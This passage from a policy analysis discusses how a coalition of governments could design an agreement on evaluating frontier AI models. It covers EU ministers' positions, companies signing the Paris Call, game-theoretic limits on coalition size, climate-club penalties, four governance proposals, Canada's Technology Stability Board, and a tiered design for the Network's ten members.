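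European governments also differed on what to do. When EU ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister said the EU should take a common position and initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News, which cites Politico. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models. France's minister wanted Europe to have an important role in shaping safety rules, and Estonia's stressed the need for a global understanding of new risks, including autonomous weapons. Poland's representative called for more investment and automated responses to cyberthreats, while Germany's said Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers.

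These aims are compatible, but they compete for money and political attention. They also concern different negotiations, since an agreement on autonomous weapons would involve defence ministries and one on model evaluations might not. The leaders of only eight of the EU's 27 member states were among the first to sign the Call for Control. The Commission can enforce the AI Act without waiting for the governments to agree on a foreign policy for AI.

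Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments should concentrate on enforcing existing laws. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and companies could carry on as before in the meantime. He wants the EU and the United States to use European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. His argument is persuasive for incidents that already break the law, but enforcement would do less to make tests comparable across borders. His proposal also depends partly on the US government, whose reluctance is one reason for forming a coalition without it.

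### Can companies sign in place of their governments?

The Paris Call partly makes up for the absence of the US government by including American companies. A promise from OpenAI or Anthropic to admit independent evaluators can be more useful than a promise from a government that has no frontier developers. The companies can give evaluators access to models before release and to models they never sell, which the coalition cannot easily obtain by regulating what is sold in its market. They can also act sooner than a legislature.

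A coalition's standard can reduce risk even if several developers refuse to follow it. Suppose that five developers each have a 10% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, and that following the standard reduces this chance to 2%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 41% when no developer follows the standard, 24% when three do, and 10% when all five do. This calculation assumes that developers who commit to the standard keep their promises and that the others do not take greater risks to get ahead.

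Enforcement is the obvious weakness. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the French group CeSIA had complained that the call lacked enforcement power. A company could admit an evaluator for two days, withhold the version without safeguards, and still claim to have kept its promise. Google and Meta, which signed the voluntary White House Accord but not the Paris Call, did not make even that promise to the coalition.

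A company also cannot promise to do what its government forbids. Britain's institute had no guarantee of access when the White House asked developers in September to hold back new models. Companies' signatures are therefore most useful when the US government is indifferent or mildly supportive, and least useful in a dispute with it over a dangerous model, which is the situation that worries the coalition most.

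EU law could strengthen the companies' promises. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluations without naming particular tests. If leading developers agree on a detailed common framework and use it, the AI Office could cite it as evidence of the state of the art. A company that had never signed the Paris Call might then have to explain why its own tests were just as good. Regulators would first have to make the framework specific enough to follow, and Google and Meta would have good reason to object if their competitors had written it without them.

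## How can a coalition be designed so that it does not sink?

A coalition can keep a demanding standard if governments lose more by staying outside than they would save on testing. Otherwise it will probably stay small, or weaken its rules to attract members. Its designers can improve the odds by deciding carefully who may join, what each member must do and how the rules change.

### How large a voluntary coalition can grow

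Nobody can force a state to keep an agreement on AI testing, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by keeping it than by leaving. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation this way.

An example with ten states shows why. Suppose strict testing lowers a state's own payoff by 2.5 units and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. If a coalition of k states tests strictly and the others do not, each member gets k − 2.5 and each outsider gets k.

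| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 0, because testing stops |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0, because testing stops |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 9 |

Three states form a stable coalition. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing to test, so they stop, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. But the coalition does not grow, because a fourth state would get 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. Even if all ten states joined, each could gain 1.5 by leaving, since the other nine would still benefit from continuing to test.

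The limit on a coalition's size depends on the problem. Barrett found that three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 can still be a "small" number for others. In the example, more states join when full cooperation would benefit each of them less. If strict testing cost 9.5, no group smaller than ten could gain from it, so all ten states would stay in, but each would gain only 0.5. At a cost of 2.5, full cooperation would give each state 7.5, yet only three join.

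Several small coalitions might do better than one. In the example, a second group of three would also be stable, and each member of both groups would then get 3.5. Research on environmental agreements is less encouraging. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett's result still holds when many players can form two agreements instead of one. With two agreements, stability also requires that no member of one wants to switch to the other.

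### Penalties for staying out

A penalty on outsiders gives states a reason to join and stay if it is above 1.5, the amount a state gains by not testing. With a penalty of 2, the fourth state would get 1 outside and 1.5 inside, so it would join. In a coalition of ten, a state that left would get 7 instead of 7.5, so it would stay.

Nordhaus (2015) made this argument for clubs about climate policy in *Climate Clubs*. He found that without sanctions, only coalitions that cut emissions very little are stable, but that small trade penalties on outsiders can sustain a large coalition. *A Climate Club Approach to International Agreements* (2015) describes a version in which members might agree on a minimum carbon price of $25 a tonne and each choose how to reach it, such as through a tax or a market in permits. Members would charge a uniform percentage tariff on imports from non-members.

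The purpose of a penalty matters as well as its size. Lashkaripour (2025) estimates in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* that adding carbon border taxes to existing tariffs would deliver only 3.4% of what the best global carbon price could achieve. A climate club, whose border taxes are penalties that countries can avoid by joining, could deliver 33% to 68%. These percentages do not carry over to AI, but the difference is relevant because Europe's rules apply to a developer's product whether or not the developer's government has joined a coalition, which gives that government little reason to join.

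A club can also withhold a benefit from outsiders instead of penalizing them, because only the difference between being inside and outside matters. For AI testing, the benefit could be computing power, shared test tools or recognition of a developer's test results in every member country. Incident warnings would be a poor choice, since an outsider that doesn't know about an attack can put members at risk too.

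Governments can direct some incentives at developers. Mengesha suggests that the quality of a company's emergency plans could affect its access to public computing power and its eligibility for government contracts. A company could also post a bond that it would forfeit if it failed to act when its own warning signs appeared. These incentives would help where a government is reluctant to join but its companies want to do business with the coalition.

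A small coalition can find it hard to start penalising outsiders. Suppose each member loses 0.2, for example in trade, for every outsider the coalition penalises. Three members facing seven outsiders would each lose 1.4, which is more than the 0.5 they gain from the coalition. Nine members facing one outsider would each lose only 0.2, and would gain 1 if it joined. A coalition that uses penalties therefore needs a large market or some other advantage at the start.

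### When a participation threshold works

A participation threshold lets an agreement take effect only after a stated number of states have joined. If all ten had to join, and the other nine would abandon the agreement after a refusal, a state that refused would get 0 instead of 7.5, so it should accept. But the other nine would get 6.5 each by going ahead without it. If the reluctant state expects them to do so, it can refuse and get 9.

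The threshold works only if the members would really abandon the agreement when too few states join. In the example, that is true of a threshold of three, because two states would lose by continuing alone. Setting the threshold at ten does not solve the problem, because if one state refuses, the other nine can sign a new treaty with a lower threshold. They could threaten to stop cooperating for several years to punish the state that refused, but this would hurt them too, and they would be tempted to resume cooperation early.

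High participation thresholds are more believable when cooperation among only some states is nearly worthless. This can be true of containing dangerous models, where a threshold would reassure states that they will not be the only careful ones.

### Rules that protect the standard

The most direct protection is to begin with a small, strict core and admit others later, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom advise, so that the least demanding governments have no vote on the original text. However, the riskiest developers may be based outside the core, and their governments may never join. Paying them to join is also difficult. In the ten-state example, a fourth state would lose 1.5 by joining. The three founders could each pay it 0.5 to cover that loss and still be 0.5 better off than before. But each founder would then have 1, and could get 3 by leaving if the other three members carried on. Payments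 to newcomers therefore work only if the founders have also bound themselves to stay, for example through a long notice period.

A coalition can also have tiers of obligation, with some members running tests and others only using the results or exchanging incident reports. A government that objects to a duty, or lacks the staff to carry it out, can take a lower tier without holding everyone else back. The worldwide arrangement on product security does this by admitting countries that accept certificates without issuing any. However, a capable but reluctant government may choose the lowest tier and still claim to belong to a strict coalition. To discourage this, members can reserve the most valuable benefits for those with the heaviest duties.

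A coalition can schedule its minimum requirements to rise unless members vote to stop the increase. For example, testers might need ten days of access to a model in the first year, fifteen in the second and twenty in the third. Under a unanimity rule, one government can normally keep an outdated minimum in place by doing nothing. With a schedule, the minimum rises if governments do nothing. However, reluctant states will study the later steps before they join, so an ambitious schedule may deter some of them. The schedule may also be wrong, because nobody knows how much access testers will need to a model three years from now.

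A coalition can safeguard the quality of its tests by admitting an institute to the testing group only after others have assessed its work. Members then do not have to trust results merely because a government issued them. An applicant could rerun a test whose results the members already know, then explain any differences. Assessors would have to repeat this check as methods changed, since an institute that can run a multiple-choice test may be unable to test AI agents. These assessments take up the time of scarce experts. They also let existing members keep out a rival, unless the criteria are public and the applicant can appeal.

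Members can limit mutual recognition to named tests. A government might accept a partner's hacking test but still run its own test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. This prevents a developer from having a model tested by the most lenient member and using the result for every purpose in every other member country. But it saves less work than full recognition, and developers may focus on the named tests and neglect other dangers. Giving each test an expiry date would limit the damage when a test becomes too easy.

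Majority voting on technical annexes prevents a single government from blocking updates. Members would agree unanimously on the main text, which sets out their duties, and put the tests and settings in an annex that a majority can change. If each of ten members has an independent 10% chance of objecting to an update, all ten will accept it about 35% of the time, and at least seven will accept it about 99% of the time. Real objections are not independent, because governments influence one another, but the difference is still likely to be large.

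Deciding what counts as technical is difficult. Grading rules, for example, can make a test stricter or more lenient, as the Network's tests of agents showed. A government that loses a vote on grading rules may feel that the majority has changed its policy without its consent. Letting it keep its old test would make it less likely to leave, but its results would no longer be comparable with other members' results.

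### Support that gives less capable members control

Giving members funds, staff and computing power can keep them from opposing a test simply because they cannot run it. The form of this support also matters. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled a test's design were at most partly independent if others controlled the resources. All twelve relied on time-limited resources, such as research grants, free computing credits or partnerships.

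More equipment is not always the solution. A fetal ultrasound study led from Spain, one of the twelve, used a single consumer-grade graphics processor. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but African institutions did not design the evaluation or carry out the analysis. They lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the work.

Adan and colleagues therefore recommend giving institutions several years of funding, dedicated computing power and a say in what they test. On the public record, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no dedicated computing power. Richer members have to pay for this kind of support and give up some control. The support also does little to change the position of a government that could run the tests but does not want them.

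### Four proposals and their rules

Four proposals combine these rules in different ways. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization to certify how well states oversee AI. Belfield would back up domestic regulation with an international agency and an agreement on chips. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, recommends moving gradually towards mutual recognition of evaluations in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Canada's government wants a Technology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations.

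| Proposal | Membership | Voting | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified jurisdictions (Trager and colleagues) | States whose oversight meets an international standard | None set out in its summary | Import bans on goods made with AI from uncertified states, and possibly no chips for them |
| International agency (Belfield) | States that accept the agency's safeguards | None set out in its outline | No advanced chips for states without a certified system of regulation |
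| Gradual recognition (World Internet Conference) | Open, with no entry test | None | None |
| Technology Stability Board (Canada) | Undecided; the FSB's members decide whom to admit | Undecided; the FSB works by consensus | Undecided; the FSB relies on peer review and reports on compliance |

Of the four plans, certifying jurisdictions is closest to Nordhaus's club. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, the organisation would assess states rather than companies, so it would not have to inspect every developer. Certified states could refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.

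The most serious difficulty is that such a ban could cover a large part of world trade. If the United States were uncertified, importers would have to do without an enormous range of products or work out which ones had involved American AI. States might not believe a threat this expensive to carry out. In the plan's favour, it borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body on money laundering that has persuaded many governments to change their laws by publicly listing those that fall short. Certification could also begin with a public list and a narrow ban, perhaps on AI services for hospitals or power stations. This would be more credible, but the penalty might be too small to persuade reluctant states to join.

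Belfield relies on chips because frontier developers need them in very large numbers. The agency would grow out of the Network and the international AI summits. It would share the benefits of AI and check whether states kept to agreed safeguards, starting with evaluations and later adding trial inspections of data centres. To stop smuggling, each advanced chip would have its own identity in a registry, and auditors would check random samples.

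Such a sanction depends on the countries that supply the chips, above all the United States, and would be hard to use against them. Belfield's best answer is that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Not all of the chip companies are American. A few governments could therefore enforce the agreement, but they could also prevent it. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if AI progress stopped depending on ever more computing power, or if developers could spread training over many sites.

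The World Internet Conference asks the least of governments, which would first exchange methods and evaluate models together, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Evaluators would state the limits of their tests and distinguish what a model can do from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. To check developers' promises, they would review records, test the model's behaviour and possibly use technical methods such as privacy-preserving audits. The project's leaders come from Beijing and Cambridge, and contributors include Alibaba, Huawei and the British Standards Institution, so the approach could include China, which is not in the Network.

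Without an entry test or a minimum standard, mutual recognition could reward the most lenient evaluator. The proposed sequence partly addresses this concern, because governments would learn about one another's methods before accepting any results. They would also be starting far from mutual recognition. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries, including eight of the Network's ten members, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and enforcement across borders. Governments could use the early stages to set entry rules, but the proposal does not require them to.

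### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a former governor of the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England, first made the comparison with the FSB. According to The Logic, an OpenAI executive said that its head, Sam Altman, had proposed a forum where countries could set AI standards, and that Carney had likened it to the FSB. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly wanted the United States to lead any such effort. In September 2026, Carney said publicly that such a board "would make sense" (CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026)).

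Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 ministers that month and said the board would evaluate models before release. The Call for Control, which Carney signed, also asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models become dangerously capable. The day it appeared, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

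Support has grown since then. Uuk reports that the three organisations calling for full enforcement of the AI Act also want the EU to back Canada's board. On 3 December, Solomon called the board urgent but did not confirm that it would be set up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Canada has not published rules for membership, voting or sanctions, so the FSB's rules are the best available guide.

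Under the charter of the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2012), a plenary of senior officials makes decisions by consensus and chooses the members. The number of seats each country gets depends on the size of its economy and financial markets, among other things. Members promise to apply international standards and undergo regular peer reviews, but the charter creates no legal obligations. The United States and China are members. Kenya is not, but the FSB consults non-members through regional groups, including one for sub-Saharan Africa.

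If the new board copied the consensus rule, a reluctant member could block a demanding standard. The Financial Stability Board's *Articles of Association* (2013) partly solve this problem by letting members withdraw at any time from a decision that conflicts with their laws or policies. The United States could then withdraw while the others went ahead, which would protect the standard's wording but exempt the government whose developers matter most.

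The board would also have a harder job than the FSB, on which it is modelled. Many of the finance ministries, central banks and supervisors that sit on the FSB can give orders to banks, but most AI safety institutes cannot give orders to developers. A peer review might therefore reveal a weakness that the institute has no power to correct. Solomon also wants the board to evaluate individual models, whereas the FSB's charter does not list inspecting individual banks among its tasks. The board would therefore need testers and access to models, as well as a place for officials to meet.

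Companies' role will need careful limits. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned against letting "a few companies in Silicon Valley" set the standards and keep competitors out. He was objecting to Anthropic's request for looser antitrust rules, but Canada's board would face the same problem if leading developers wrote its tests. The board could consult developers on whether a test works and still let only governments vote.

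### A design for the Network's ten members

The Network's members appear to work by consensus, so one government could probably block a stricter system inside it. Those that want one could sign a separate agreement on evaluations, open to all ten. It could work as follows, with the figures as a starting point for negotiation:

1. **Two tiers.** Every participant exchanges methods and incident warnings. Those in the testing tier also run joint evaluations and accept one another's results.
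2. **Entry.** An institute enters the testing tier by reproducing a known result while two other participants observe. It does so again every two years.
3. **Named tests.** Recognition begins with tests of hacking by agents and of a model's safeguards. Each test expires after 18 months unless the testing tier renews it.
4. **A rising floor.** A result counts only if the testers had at least ten days of access, including to a version without safeguards, and kept full logs. The minimum rises by five days a year for two years unless two-thirds of the testing tier vote to stop it. Anyone may demand more.
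5. **Voting.** Changes to the main text need consensus, while two-thirds of the testing tier can change the list of tests. An outvoted institute can keep its old test, but the others need not accept the results.
6. **Support.** Richer participants pay for computing power and training for five years. Each institute that receives help leads part of a joint evaluation.
7. **Start.** The agreement takes effect when three bodies have qualified for the testing tier, including the EU AI Office.

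The floor determines whether other countries accept a test result, because an institute that relies on voluntary access cannot guarantee how much a developer will provide. If a company offered three days of access, Britain's institute could still use them, but other countries would not accept the result. The company would have a reason to offer ten days, since one test could then satisfy several governments.

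Requiring the EU to participate would be a credible threshold. Its AI Office tests models and enforces the law. Without it, the joint result would do little to help a developer meet a binding duty, and the other participants would have much less to offer. Britain and Singapore would probably qualify early, because both ran models in all three joint exercises. Canada and Kenya have no record of doing so and could begin in the other tier with support.

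The agreement could fail if the AI Office did not rely on its partners' results. EU law makes the Office responsible for judging whether a developer has complied, so it could treat a British test as evidence but probably could not promise to accept the test's conclusion. If the Office repeated every test, the developer would gain little from the longer access. Governments might then save more by staying out and reading what the participants publish than they would gain by joining.

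The US government could also ask American developers to withhold unreleased models from the institutes, as it did for a time in September 2026. The institutes could then apply the agreement only to models already on sale, whatever the voting rule. Joining would give the United States a reason to keep access open, but it might insist on a lower minimum as a condition. The others should offer it the lower tier before they agree to weaken the test.

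Even if access continued, the agreed minimum could become the most that institutes get. If institutes that used to get 25 days with a model now got exactly ten, the agreement would have made their tests worse, and participants would need to raise the minimum sooner than planned.

The rising floor could also drive members away. A government that dislikes the 20-day requirement can move to the lower tier, and each departure leaves fewer countries where a result counts. Developers would have less reason to provide the access. The testing tier could end up with only Britain, Singapore and the EU, which would keep the standard high but leave most of the Network outside the tier.
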